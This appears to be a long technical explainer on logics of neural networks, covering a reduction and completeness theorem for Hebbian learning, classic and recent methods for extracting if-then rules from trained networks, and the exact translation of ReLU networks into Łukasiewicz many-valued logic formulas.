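In the puffin network t is 1, there are four neurons, and w is −2, from the inhibition of fly. With η = 1 this gives 1 + 8 = 9 repetitions. These are meant to make each strengthened connection strong enough to activate its target on its own, even if every inhibiting neuron is active. The formula gives more repetitions than necessary. An increase of t − w, here 3, would already outweigh the worst inhibition, and the table shows that 2 is enough in this network.

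### The reduction theorem

Let Reach(S) be the set of neurons to which some path of connections leads from S, including S itself. If Prop′ is propagation after the network has learned A to the fixed point, then for every pattern B

Prop′(B) = Prop(B ∪ (Prop(A) ∩ Reach(Prop(A) ∩ Prop(B)))).

The right-hand side refers only to the network as it was before learning. One finds the neurons that A and B both activate, follows the connections forward from them, and, of the neurons along the way, keeps those that A activates. Activating these together with B in the old network gives the result for the network after learning.

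For the puffin network, A is puffin and B is penguin. Puffin activates itself, bird and fly, while penguin activates itself and bird, so the overlap is bird. A connection leads from bird to fly, which is also in Prop(puffin). Following the theorem, we therefore switch on penguin, bird and fly in the old network, which stays in that state, so Prop′(penguin) = {penguin, bird, fly}. Direct calculation gives the same result, since after nine repetitions fly receives 10 from bird and −2 from penguin, a total of 8.

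Schultz Kisby and colleagues prove the theorem by induction over the layers. Suppose B's activity first meets Prop(A) in some layer. All the strengthened connections start at neurons in Prop(A), so none carries a signal up to that layer, and the network behaves as before. In later layers, the full wiring gives every neuron in Prop(A) a strengthened connection from the meeting point, and these neurons turn on despite any inhibition. Neurons outside Prop(A) keep their old weights, so they respond as they would in the old network if someone switched on the Prop(A) neurons by hand.

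The formula could be wrong if some connections were missing. Suppose the only path from bird to fly ran through a neuron that puffin doesn't activate, and that puffin activated fly directly. Reach would still include fly, so the formula would predict that penguin activates fly. But learning puffin would strengthen neither connection on the path, so penguin wouldn't activate fly.

The outer Prop in the formula accounts for both failures of the 2022 axioms. The extra neurons may inhibit something that B used to activate, as with the black-and-white animals, or combine with B to activate something new. If Prop(A) and Prop(B) have no neuron in common, there are no extra neurons and learning A does not affect B.

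The theorem also shows that no choice of weights could have kept penguin from activating fly after learning. In any network in the class that satisfies puffin ⇒ bird, puffin ⇒ fly, penguin ⇒ bird and bird ⇒ fly, bird lies in the overlap of Prop(puffin) and Prop(penguin), fly lies within reach of bird, and puffin activates fly. So once the network has learned puffin to the fixed point, penguin activates fly, however strong the inhibition was.

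A complete table of Prop, together with the wiring, is therefore enough to produce the complete table for the network after learning. In the puffin network, learning changes the final state for four of the 16 starting patterns. These are the patterns that include penguin but not fly, and each of them gains fly.

### "After learning A, B holds"

To turn the theorem into axioms, Schultz Kisby and colleagues use formulas that denote sets of neurons. "Not" is the complement, as in the 2022 paper, but "and" is the intersection instead of the union. The formula ⟨T⟩φ denotes Prop of φ's set, and ⟨K⟩φ denotes Reach of it. The formula [φ]ψ, read "after learning φ, ψ holds", denotes the set that ψ denotes in the network that results from applying Hebb* to φ's set. The duals Tφ and Kφ abbreviate ¬⟨T⟩¬φ and ¬⟨K⟩¬φ, so Kφ holds at a neuron if φ holds there and at every neuron with a path leading to it.

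In terms of ⟨K⟩ and ⟨T⟩, the reduction axioms are these:

| Axiom | Reason |
|---|---|
| [φ]p ↔ p, for an atom p | Atoms keep their neurons. |
| [φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[φ]ψ | The complement doesn't depend on weights. |
| [φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ [φ]ψ ∧ [φ]χ | Nor does the intersection. |
| [φ]⟨K⟩ψ ↔ ⟨K⟩[φ]ψ | Learning adds and removes no connections. |
| [φ]⟨T⟩ψ ↔ ⟨T⟩([φ]ψ ∨ (⟨T⟩φ ∧ ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩φ ∧ ⟨T⟩[φ]ψ))) | This is the reduction theorem. |

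Each axiom moves the learning operator further inside the formula, until it stands in front of atoms and disappears. For example, [puffin]⟨T⟩penguin, the set that penguin activates after the network has learned puffin, becomes

⟨T⟩(penguin ∨ (⟨T⟩puffin ∧ ⟨K⟩(⟨T⟩puffin ∧ ⟨T⟩penguin))),

which one can evaluate in the untrained network. The result is again penguin, bird and fly. Since the last axiom has two copies of [φ]ψ on its right-hand side, a formula with many nested T's can grow exponentially in translation.

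The published version of the last axiom uses T and K instead:

[φ]Tψ ↔ T([φ]ψ ∧ (Tφ ∨ K(Tφ ∨ T[φ]ψ))).

This contains a slip, because replacing ⟨T⟩ and ⟨K⟩ by their duals turns ⟨T⟩φ into T¬φ, not Tφ. The difference matters when φ is a tautology, which denotes all the neurons. Tφ is then true everywhere, the bracket after "and" drops out, and the axiom implies that learning φ has no effect on propagation. But in the puffin network, learning with all four neurons on raises the weight from bird to fly to 10 and the weight from penguin to fly to 7, and penguin then activates fly. The reduction theorem is unaffected. However, Schultz Kisby and colleagues also use the printed axiom to explain in words what a Hebbian learner learns, as a change in what counts as plausible for it, and that explanation would need rewriting.

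A similar confusion affects the conditional. They say that Tφ → ψ expresses φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that Prop of φ's set contains ψ's set. This is correct in the 2022 paper, where T stands for propagation and → for "contains". In the 2024 paper, ⟨T⟩ is propagation, and Tφ denotes the neurons that stay off when one switches on everything outside φ's set. For example, switching on puffin, bird and fly leaves penguin off, so T penguin denotes just the penguin neuron. "T penguin → bird" is therefore false at that neuron, even though switching on penguin activates bird. The formula ψ → ⟨T⟩φ, in this case bird → ⟨T⟩penguin, expresses what they intend. One could instead keep Tφ → ψ and let each atom denote the complement of the pattern one switches on, but then [φ] would train the network on the wrong neurons.

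With the conditional corrected, the language can express the kind of guarantee that Schultz Kisby and colleagues hope to build into networks for alignment. In their example, a network must classify ψ as ρ and still do so after learning φ. The corrected formula is (ρ → ⟨T⟩ψ) ∧ [φ](ρ → ⟨T⟩ψ).

### What the completeness theorem assumes

The base language consists of the formulas without a learning operator. The completeness theorem is that if a list of axioms is complete for the base language, adding the reduction axioms makes it complete for the full language. The proof starts with a formula that cannot be derived. Its translation into the base language fails in some network, and the original formula fails there too, because the two denote the same neurons in every network.

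Schultz Kisby and colleagues describe this as, to their knowledge, the first completeness theorem for any learning policy on neural networks. They leave open whether any list of laws is complete for the base language. Leitgeb's theorem covers propagation alone, and Reach alone obeys familiar laws, but the two may interact. One law that connects them is Kφ → Tφ, which holds because activity spreads only along connections. The researchers do not know whether this law is sufficient.

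Their companion theorem on model building also depends on an assumption. If every consistent set of base formulas has a network that satisfies it, then so does every consistent set of formulas in the full language. A few small sets, not from the paper, show how far that assumption can hold.

With truth at every neuron, the assumption already fails for {¬p}. It also fails for {p, ¬Kp}, because if p holds at every neuron, so does Kp, and ¬Kp holds nowhere. Yet the set ought to be consistent, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of p → Kp, and that formula is false at the fly neuron of the puffin network when p stands for fly. (One of the printed axioms, K(φ → ψ) ↔ (Kφ → Kψ), does allow a proof of p → Kp. It should run from left to right only.)

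This set is also satisfiable under the poster's definition, which evaluates truth at a single neuron. At the fly neuron, fly is true but K fly is false, because paths lead there from bird, penguin and puffin, where fly is not true. Two further sets cause problems under both definitions.

No network satisfies the set {K⟨K⟩p, ¬⟨K⟩Kp} at any neuron, but the base axioms, even with the correction above, don't rule it out. Following connections backwards from any neuron eventually leads to an input neuron, which has no incoming connections. If K⟨K⟩p holds at the starting neuron, the input neuron must be reachable from a neuron where p holds. Only the input neuron can reach itself, so p holds there. Then Kp holds there too, and ⟨K⟩Kp holds at the starting neuron. However, the axioms are also true of a structure with two points that can each reach the other, where p holds at only one point and propagation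 adds nothing. Both formulas in the set hold in that structure, so the listed axioms are incomplete and lack at least one law that excludes cycles. The Loop axiom also needs a correction, because it is valid only as a rule of inference from premises that hold at every neuron.

The other set is infinite. For each number k, it contains a formula that is true at a neuron if there are k neurons behind it, one behind another, at which p is alternately true and false. Any finite part of the set holds at the last neuron of a deep enough network. The whole set holds in no network, because it would require infinitely many neurons and the networks are finite. The set is still consistent, because a derivation can use only finitely many premises.

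A weaker claim could still be true, namely that for some longer list of base axioms, every finite consistent set of formulas holds at some neuron of some network. The translation would then extend this claim to formulas about learning.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues say they verified the proofs of their main theorem and its main supporting lemmas in Lean 4, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. In the instructions submitted with the code, they mention goals marked "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof, and promise to fill them in during the review. They don't claim to have verified the completeness of the base logic, for which there was no proof to check.

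### Single updates and other kinds of training

In practice one would want guarantees for each training step, not only for a fixed point that may be many steps away. Schultz Kisby and colleagues say this would require a complete logic for the single update, which is not trivial to find. A small change to the puffin network shows that such a logic can't come from reduction axioms in the same base language. If the inhibition from penguin to fly is weakened from −2 to −1, all 16 starting patterns still lead to the same final states before learning. The connections are also the same, so every base formula denotes the same neurons in both versions. After one update on puffin, the weight from bird to fly is 2 in both. When penguin is switched on, fly receives 1 in the altered network and comes on, but receives 0 in the original and stays off. No formula about Prop and Reach can predict this difference,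 so a logic of single updates would have to include something about the sizes of the weights. At the fixed point the difference disappears, because the strengthened connections outweigh any inhibition.

Their talk slides list two further goals. One is to cover stabilised versions of Hebb's rule, such as Oja's rule, under which weights approach a limit instead of growing without end. The other is backpropagation, which they call their major long-term goal. The present framework does not model correct answers or gradual convergence, and its neurons are only on or off. Schultz Kisby's CV from October 2024 lists the 2024 paper first among the publications, and the three do not seem to have published an extension to single updates or backpropagation since.

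Other researchers have described training in logical terms without tying it to Hebb's rule. Aravanis treats the sequence of formulas that a binary network passes through during training as a series of belief changes. His earlier work modeled these changes with a crude operation called full-meet. He argues that two more refined operations, lexicographic revision and moderate contraction, better model the gradual course of training.

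Leuştean and Macovei (2025), in *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training*, work with graded activations between 0 and 1. They represent a network as a formula and the actions of starting, carrying out and stopping training as operators, so a training run becomes a chain of deductions. They implement and certify these deductions in Lean 4, and they also applied the method to a real dataset. The underlying general logic has a completeness theorem, but its models are abstract structures of points and relations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a neural network for every consistent set of formulas. Their deductions follow one training run step by step from given starting weights. The reduction theorem can skip these steps because Hebb* ends in a state that depends on the old network only through Prop and Reach.

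## Extracting if-then rules from trained feedforward networks

No theorem like the one for Hebb's rule is available for networks trained by backpropagation, so any rules have to come from the trained network. Decompositional methods work out from the weights which inputs activate each neuron. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, collect its outputs for many inputs, and fit a readable model to them.

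### Rules from the weights of one neuron

Suppose a neuron has three binary inputs and switches on when 2a + b + c is at least 3. Without a, the sum can't exceed 2, and a alone contributes only 2, so the neuron switches on only when a and at least one other input are on. Its minimal rules are "on if a and b" and "on if a and c". Dropping a condition from either rule would make it false. A shorter way to write both is "on if a and at least one of b, c".

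The standard method of the early 1990s searched for if-then rules by testing sets of a unit's incoming connections. It began with single connections, went on to pairs and larger sets, and kept every set whose weights were enough to reach the unit's threshold regardless of the values of the other inputs. The number of sets doubles with each additional connection, so in practice every program limited the search.

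Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that the resulting rules often repeat one pattern in many variants. Four separate rules might together mean "on if at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E hold". Their MofN algorithm looks for this pattern directly:

1. Group the neuron's incoming connections by similar weight.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
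3. Delete the groups that make no difference to whether the neuron is on.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each neuron as a rule about weighted counts, and simplify it to "at least M of these N" where possible.

In one of their examples, a neuron has four connections with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. If the threshold is 11, the four weak connections and one strong one fall short at 10.5, while two strong ones exceed it at 12.2 without any weak ones. The algorithm therefore deletes the weak group, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

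Towell and Shavlik tested the method on networks that KBANN had built from biologists' rules about DNA. One task was to recognise promoters, the short sequences that start the expression of a gene. The older method extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 conditions from these networks. MofN reduced a promoter network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules, some of them with weighted counts. The rules also showed that, after training, the network no longer used the biologists' rules about the twist of the DNA helix.

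On the training examples, the MofN rules agreed with the promoter networks 99 per cent of the time. On the other task, finding the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence, agreement was 93 per cent, against 86 per cent for the older method. But the MofN rules were a poor guide to the network's mistakes, because they agreed with it 95 per cent of the time when it was right and only 31 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

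Rules that differ from the network they were extracted from can be more accurate than it is. On the MONK's problems, the extracted rules usually became fully correct with fewer training examples than the network needed. Towell and Shavlik suggest that this is because deleting weak connections removes accidental correlations that the network has picked up. This helps someone who wants good rules about robots or DNA, but the rules misdescribe the network on every input where they correct it. Towell and Shavlik do not claim that their method is sound or complete. They accept that, short of copying a neuron and its connections exactly, nothing limits the kinds of error the rules may contain.

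### Hidden neurons that are partly on

Both methods assume that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off. But backpropagation needs neurons whose activation changes smoothly, and training doesn't always push those activations to the extremes. When it doesn't, the methods can go wrong, as a small network shows.

Let s = 2a + b + c as before, but let the neuron's activation be 1/(1 + e^(2.5 − s)). This is 0.38 when s is 2, 0.62 when s is 3 and 0.82 when s is 4. Rounding the activation to 0 or 1 gives the neuron from the last example. A second hidden neuron applies the same function to three more inputs, d, e and f. The output neuron adds the two hidden activations and switches on if the total is at least 1.4.

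When activations are rounded, the output neuron is on exactly when both hidden neurons are on. Combining the neurons' rules gives "the output is on if a, b, d and e are on". But when only those four inputs are on, the output neuron receives 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24 and stays off. The combined rule is therefore wrong for the network, even though each neuron's rule is correct after rounding.

A more cautious extractor could count each active hidden neuron as 0.62, the lowest activation it can have when it is on. That would prevent false rules, but two such neurons guarantee a total of only 1.24, so the extractor would find no rule for the output, even though the output does come on in some cases, such as when all six inputs are on and the total is 1.64.

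The example also shows that a fidelity figure can mean little by itself when one output is rare. Of the 64 input patterns, five switch the output on, while the combined rules predict nine. The rules agree with the network on 60 patterns, a fidelity of 94 per cent. An empty set of rules, which always predicts that the output is off, misses all five "on" patterns but still agrees with the network on the other 59, a fidelity of 92 per cent.

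### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik use the TREPAN algorithm to build a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of tests, without examining the hidden neurons. For the neuron above, the tree would test whether a is on and then whether at least one of b and c is. TREPAN can use this short form because it allows M-of-N conditions as tests.

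An ordinary tree-learning program has only the training examples, few of which reach the lower branches. TREPAN can add to them by generating random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to a branch and running the network on them. It draws each feature's value according to its frequency in the training data. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question. It always extended the tree where the estimated gain in fidelity was largest, and it stopped at 15 questions.

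Craven and Shavlik compared the results with C4.5, a program that learns trees directly from the data. All figures are percentages of test examples:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

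The trees were also small, averaging 10 questions for protein-coding DNA, against 155 for C4.5's trees. The promoter figures again show a difference between accuracy and fidelity. With only two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, one of them is right. The percentages imply that the tree was right in about two out of five disagreements.

TREPAN needs only the answers a classifier gives, so it works with any classifier, but the tree it produces contains no information about how the network arrives at those answers. The tree is also approximate by design. A branch ends once there is high confidence that at least 95 per cent of the inputs reaching it get the same answer from the network.

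### Proving a rule with intervals

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) presented validity interval analysis, a way to prove a rule for all the inputs it covers, even when these are real numbers and the hidden neurons have graded activations. The method assigns each neuron an interval that its activation must lie in. To test a rule of the form "if the inputs lie within these limits, the output is on", one assumes that the inputs lie within the limits but the output is off. Linear programming is then used forwards and backwards through the layers to remove activations that don't fit the intervals of the neighbouring neurons. If an interval becomes empty, no counterexample exists and the rule is true.

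In the six-input network, the method can prove the rule "on if a, b, c, d and e". Whatever f is, these inputs fix one hidden neuron's activation at 0.82 and keep the other's between 0.62 and 0.82. The output would be off only if the two activations added up to less than 1.4, which would require the second to be below 0.58. No value in the second neuron's interval meets this condition, so the output must be on.

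If no interval becomes empty, the rule may still be true, because Thrun's method analyses the layers separately. Suppose two hidden neurons copy inputs a and b, and a third takes their average. An output neuron that adds the copies and subtracts twice the average always receives 0, so with a threshold of 1 it never comes on. But the intervals give only each neuron's range, so they allow the impossible combination in which both copies are 1 and the average is 0. Refuting a rule requires an actual input that breaks it, or a proof of the opposite rule for some of the inputs it covers.

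Thrun applied the method to a network with five hidden neurons that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. He wanted rules for telling safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Starting from a random position, the program widened the limits on the joint angles step by step for as long as it could prove the rule. One rule had only two conditions, that the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, and covered 17.1 per cent of all positions. Later rules added less, with the first 10 covering 30.2 per cent of positions, the first 1,000 covering 61.6 per cent, and the first 10,000 covering 84.4 per cent.

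All these rules are sound, but no finite set of them will be complete, because each rule describes a box and the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Rules with general linear conditions would fit the border better, but Wurm proves that even checking whether a given set of such rules is exhaustive is co-NP-hard. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

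### Skipping most of the truth table

With binary inputs, completeness is within reach, and an extractor need not always run the whole truth table to get it. In the neuron with 2a + b + c, switching on another input never lowers the sum. If the neuron is on for some pattern, it is also on for every larger pattern, and if it is off, it is also off for every smaller one. Four runs are therefore enough to settle all eight rows:

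| Inputs switched on | Neuron | What follows without a run |
|---|---|---|
| b, c | off | off for b alone, for c alone and for no input |
| a | off | nothing further |
| a, b | on | on for a, b and c together |
| a, c | on | nothing further |

The smallest input patterns that turn the neuron on are its minimal rules. How much work this saves depends on the neuron. If a neuron has 20 inputs and turns on only when all of them are on, the extractor needs 21 runs instead of about a million. If any 10 of the 20 are enough, it still has to test every pattern with nine or ten inputs on, about a third of all possible patterns.

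Garcez and colleagues based their 2001 method on a partial ordering of a network's input patterns. Pruning rules use the ordering to narrow the search, and simplification rules then shrink the extracted rule set. They proved that the extraction is sound and complete for a class of networks they call regular. Whether a network is regular depends on the structure of its weights.

Negative weights alone don't invalidate the argument. For example, suppose a neuron is on when 2a + b − c is at least 2. If c′ stands for 1 − c, this is the same as requiring 2a + b + c′ to be at least 3. The earlier search therefore applies, with "c is off" in place of "c is on", and gives the rules "on if a and b" and "on if a and not c". This "not" can be default negation, as in the program for the penguin network, so that the conclusion follows from a alone but is withdrawn when c is added. Garcez and colleagues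 designed their method to capture such nonmonotonic rules.

The ordering argument fails when an input can push the output in either direction. If the output is on when exactly one of a and b is on, switching on a turns the output on when b is off and turns it off when b is on. Replacing a with "not a" doesn't fix this. The problem can't arise in a single neuron, because each input has only one weight, with one sign. Garcez and colleagues show that non-regular networks always contain regular parts, so their method extracts rules from these parts and combines them in a way that preserves soundness. They state in the 1998 report of the same work that this required giving up completeness. The cautious extractor in the six-input example shows how completeness can be lost.

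Under default negation, a missing rule leads to a wrong answer, so the loss of completeness is more serious than it sounds. In the six-input network, a program with no rules contains no false "on" rule, but it yields "off" for all five patterns that switch the output on. A program whose if-then rules are all sound can therefore be wrong about the network unless it is also complete. Garcez and colleagues report very high fidelity in tests on traditional examples and real-world problems. This is reassuring for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't replace the missing proof for networks outside the regular class.

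### When there is only one shortest program

Even a complete set of rules may be needlessly long, and two extractors may return different sets. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* (2005), Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler asked when the data determine a single irredundant program. They start from the full truth table. For the neuron with 2a + b + c, writing a rule for each row where it is on produces three rules: "a and b", "a and c", and "a and b and c". Their algorithm instead goes through the input patterns from smallest to largest and adds a rule only if no earlier rule covers the pattern, so it skips the third rule.

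If switching on more inputs never switches an output off, exactly one program without negation or redundant rules provably matches the network. It is also the shortest program without negation that does so. For these networks, any two correct extractors that remove redundancy must therefore return the same rules.

With negation, uniqueness is lost. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of the rules "p if q" and "p if not q", which together mean simply "p", although neither rule makes the other redundant. Sometimes there isn't even a shorter version to prefer. An output that is on when the inputs a, b and c are not all alike has this description:

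- on if a and not b
- on if b and not c
- on if c and not a

Swapping "on" and "off" for all three inputs gives another set of rules, "b and not a", "c and not b" and "a and not c", which is the same length and also correct. Both sets completely describe the network's inputs and outputs, but they give different reasons for the same answer. When a and b are on and c is off, the output follows from "b and not c" in the set above, but from "a and not c" in the new set. A user who sees only one set could easily mistake an arbitrary choice for a fact about the network.

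### Rules from image classifiers

The algorithm of Lehmann and colleagues needs the complete truth table, so it can't be used on images. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method designed for larger networks. In a chosen layer, NeuroLogic finds the neurons that are active for nearly all training examples of one class, and then finds the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to them. For each contributing neuron, it looks for the activation threshold that best separates the class from the rest. The statement "this neuron is above its threshold" is then an atom. Each combination of true and false atoms that occurs among the training examples of the class becomes a conjunction, and these conjunctions are joined with "or" to form a rule. Finally, researchers try to determine what in the input makes each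 atom true.

Geng and colleagues applied NeuroLogic to a network with four layers of 256 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. The rule for a digit contained 1,636.5 conjunctions on average. The rules classified 89.38 per cent of the test images correctly, against 97.64 per cent for the network. When the researchers also replaced the atoms with pixel templates, accuracy fell to 83.44 per cent. For ResNet50, a much larger network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, they used 15 atoms and an average of 236 conjunctions per class. These rules were 71.27 per cent accurate, against 76.13 per cent for the network.

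They describe the rules as a faithful approximation but offer no proof of soundness or completeness. For these two networks, they compare accuracies without reporting how often the rules and the network agree. The omission makes little difference for the digits, because two classifiers that are both right on most images must agree on most images. But for ResNet50, the fidelity could be anywhere from 47 to 95 per cent if both accuracies refer to the same photographs.

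The short rules that Geng and colleagues present in words are easier to read. One of them classifies a picture as an English springer spaniel if it shows a nose, ears and legs, and this rule fits all 892 springer pictures they counted. But nearly every dog has a nose, ears and legs, and ResNet50 has to distinguish springers from many other breeds. The rule's atoms may well make this distinction, since each is a threshold on a particular neuron. That neuron could respond more strongly to a springer's ears than to a terrier's, but describing the atom as "ears" omits the difference.

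## ReLU networks as formulas of many-valued logic

Rules that treat hidden neurons as either on or off give wrong results when the neurons are partly on, as in the six-input network above. A logic with degrees of truth avoids this problem, and it allows an exact translation for a very common kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the sum t if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A network of ReLUs divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat borders and computes a linear function on each.

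### Connectives as small networks

In Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. The brightness of a pixel, for example, can serve directly as the truth value of an atom. Each connective is a piece of arithmetic that a few ReLUs can carry out:

| Formula | Truth value | As a network | For x = 0.7, y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 0.3 |
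| x ⊕ y ("or") | min(1, x + y) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 |
| x ⊙ y ("and") | max(0, x + y − 1) | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
| x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − ReLU(x − y) | 0.9 |

These are the ordinary connectives when x and y are 0 or 1, but they behave differently for values in between. In propositional logic, "x or x" is equivalent to x, but the value of x ⊕ x is 2x, capped at 1, so combining a half-true statement with itself gives a fully true one.

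McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function from the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] is the truth function of some formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, where b and every mᵢ are integers. No formula has the truth function x/2, for example, because the coefficient 1/2 is not an integer. Every formula has a truth function of this kind because the connectives do, and combining such functions gives another. Proving the converse requires constructing a formula for each such function.

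Two extended logics fill this gap. Rational Łukasiewicz logic adds connectives that divide a truth value by a whole number, and Riesz Łukasiewicz logic adds ones that multiply it by any real number from 0 to 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) credits Amato, Di Nola and Gerla with matching the rational logic to networks with rational weights, and Di Nola, Gerla and Leuştean with matching the Riesz logic to networks with real weights. The neurons in these networks use the clipped ReLU σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which limits outputs to the range from 0 to 1.

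### From a network to a formula

Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm for ordinary ReLU networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. With integer weights and biases it has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU with clipped ones. Since the inputs are bounded, so is the sum that each neuron receives. If the sum never exceeds 1, ReLU and σ agree. Otherwise, use ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) + …, with enough terms to reach the highest possible sum.
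2. Write a formula for each clipped neuron by removing one input at a time. If x is an input and r is the rest of the sum, then σ(x + r) = (σ(r) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(r + 1). For an input with a negative weight, first use σ(t) = ¬σ(1 − t). Stop when the remaining terms are constant.
3. Substitute the formulas of each layer into those of the next, until the output is a formula in the network's inputs.

The identity in step 2 can be checked by cases. If r is at least 0, then σ(r + 1) is 1 and the left bracket equals σ(x + r). If r lies between −1 and 0, then σ(r) is 0, and x ⊙ (r + 1) equals max(0, x + r). If r is below −1, both sides are 0.

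A graded version of the at-least-two neuron is σ(a + b + c − 1). Removing a gives (σ(b + c − 1) ⊕ a) ⊙ σ(b + c), which is

((b ⊙ c) ⊕ a) ⊙ (b ⊕ c).

When every input is 0 or 1, the extracted formula is true if at least two inputs are 1. The more familiar formula (a ⊙ b) ⊕ (a ⊙ c) ⊕ (b ⊙ c) is true in the same cases, but the two can differ when inputs lie between 0 and 1. If all three inputs are 0.6, the neuron and the extracted formula give 0.8, while the familiar formula gives 0.6. A truth table would not reveal this difference because it covers only inputs of 0 and 1.

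A network with a hidden layer needs all three steps. Zhang and Bölcskei use the example of the "hat" function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Step 1 splits ReLU(2x) into σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1), and merging equal neurons simplifies the output to σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1). Step 2 gives x ⊕ x and x ⊙ x for the two hidden neurons, and u ⊙ ¬v for the output neuron, where u and v are the hidden neurons' outputs. Step 3 gives (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

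Training rarely produces integer weights. For rational weights, the algorithm writes a neuron's weights and bias over a common denominator s, splits the neuron into s neurons with integer weights, and divides each of their formulas by s. This version covers any network on a computer, because computers store weights as binary fractions, but a single weight with ten binary places can require 1,024 copies of its neuron. For real weights, step 2 first removes whole multiples of an input and then the fractional remainder, using the multiplication connectives of the Riesz logic.

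### Deep networks and shorter formulas

The extracted formula is exact, but it can be long. Zhang and Bölcskei measure its length by counting every occurrence of a variable. For one clipped neuron with integer weights, they prove that the length is at most 2ᵐ − 1, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The length of the formula also depends on how the network computes its function. Applying the hat function s times produces a sawtooth with 2ˢ linear pieces. A deep network can do this with s copies of the hat network in sequence, and its formula has length 4ˢ because each substitution replaces every x with a formula containing four x's. A network with a single hidden layer needs a neuron for each piece, with weights of 2ˢ, and its formula grows double-exponentially in s. For a sawtooth with eight pieces, both networks give formulas that describe the function exactly, but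 the deep network's formula has length 64, while the shallow network's has length 6,865 if the algorithm removes the inputs of each neuron in order.

Zhang and Bölcskei also generated 500 random formulas for each length from 4 to 14, turned them into networks, and extracted formulas again. The formulas extracted from deep networks were almost as short as the originals, while those from shallow networks for the same functions were much longer. Zhang and Bölcskei conclude that a deep network encodes algebraic information which the algorithm can recover, and that extraction from trained networks can therefore preserve algebraic structure in the training data. The first conclusion follows from the test, but the second needs more evidence, because the researchers had built these deep networks connective by connective from the formulas to be recovered. The test doesn't show that training would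 arrange neurons in such an orderly way.

### Two networks for the same function

Many networks and many formulas can represent the same function. Some ways of turning one network into an equivalent one are well known, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, or multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes stay within one layer, but other equivalent networks differ across several. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic account for all equivalences between networks.

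The axioms are equations between formulas, called the MV axioms (for "many-valued"). Most are familiar from propositional logic. Both ⊕ and ⊙ are commutative and associative, double negations cancel, and z ⊕ ¬z = 1 and z ⊙ ¬z = 0. A less familiar one is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x,

which holds because both sides equal the larger of x and y. Adding the equation x ⊕ x = x would turn the system into ordinary Boolean algebra.

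Chang's completeness theorem states that if two formulas have the same truth function, one can be turned into the other in finitely many steps, each replacing part of the formula using one of these equations. In propositional logic this is easy to show, because one can rewrite both formulas as their common truth table. Here there are infinitely many inputs, so there is no finite table and the proof is much harder.

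Two small networks for x ⊕ y show how this carries over to networks:

- Network A computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).
- Network B computes ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1).

In network A, the hidden neuron has the formula ¬(x ⊕ y), and the output negates it, so the whole formula is ¬¬(x ⊕ y). In network B, the sum x + y can reach 2, so step 1 splits the first hidden neuron into σ(x + y) and σ(x + y − 1). Call these p and q, and call the other hidden neuron r. The output σ(p + q − r) has the formula ((q ⊙ ¬r) ⊕ p) ⊙ (q ⊕ ¬r). Now p is x ⊕ y, while q and r are both x ⊙ y, and substitution gives

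(((x ⊙ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y)) ⊕ (x ⊕ y)) ⊙ ((x ⊙ y) ⊕ ¬(x ⊙ y)).

The axioms reduce the part before the first ⊕ (x ⊕ y) to 0 and the last bracket to 1, leaving (0 ⊕ (x ⊕ y)) ⊙ 1, which reduces to x ⊕ y. The formula from network A also reduces to x ⊕ y when its double negation cancels. Following one derivation forward and the other in reverse rewrites either network's formula into the other's.

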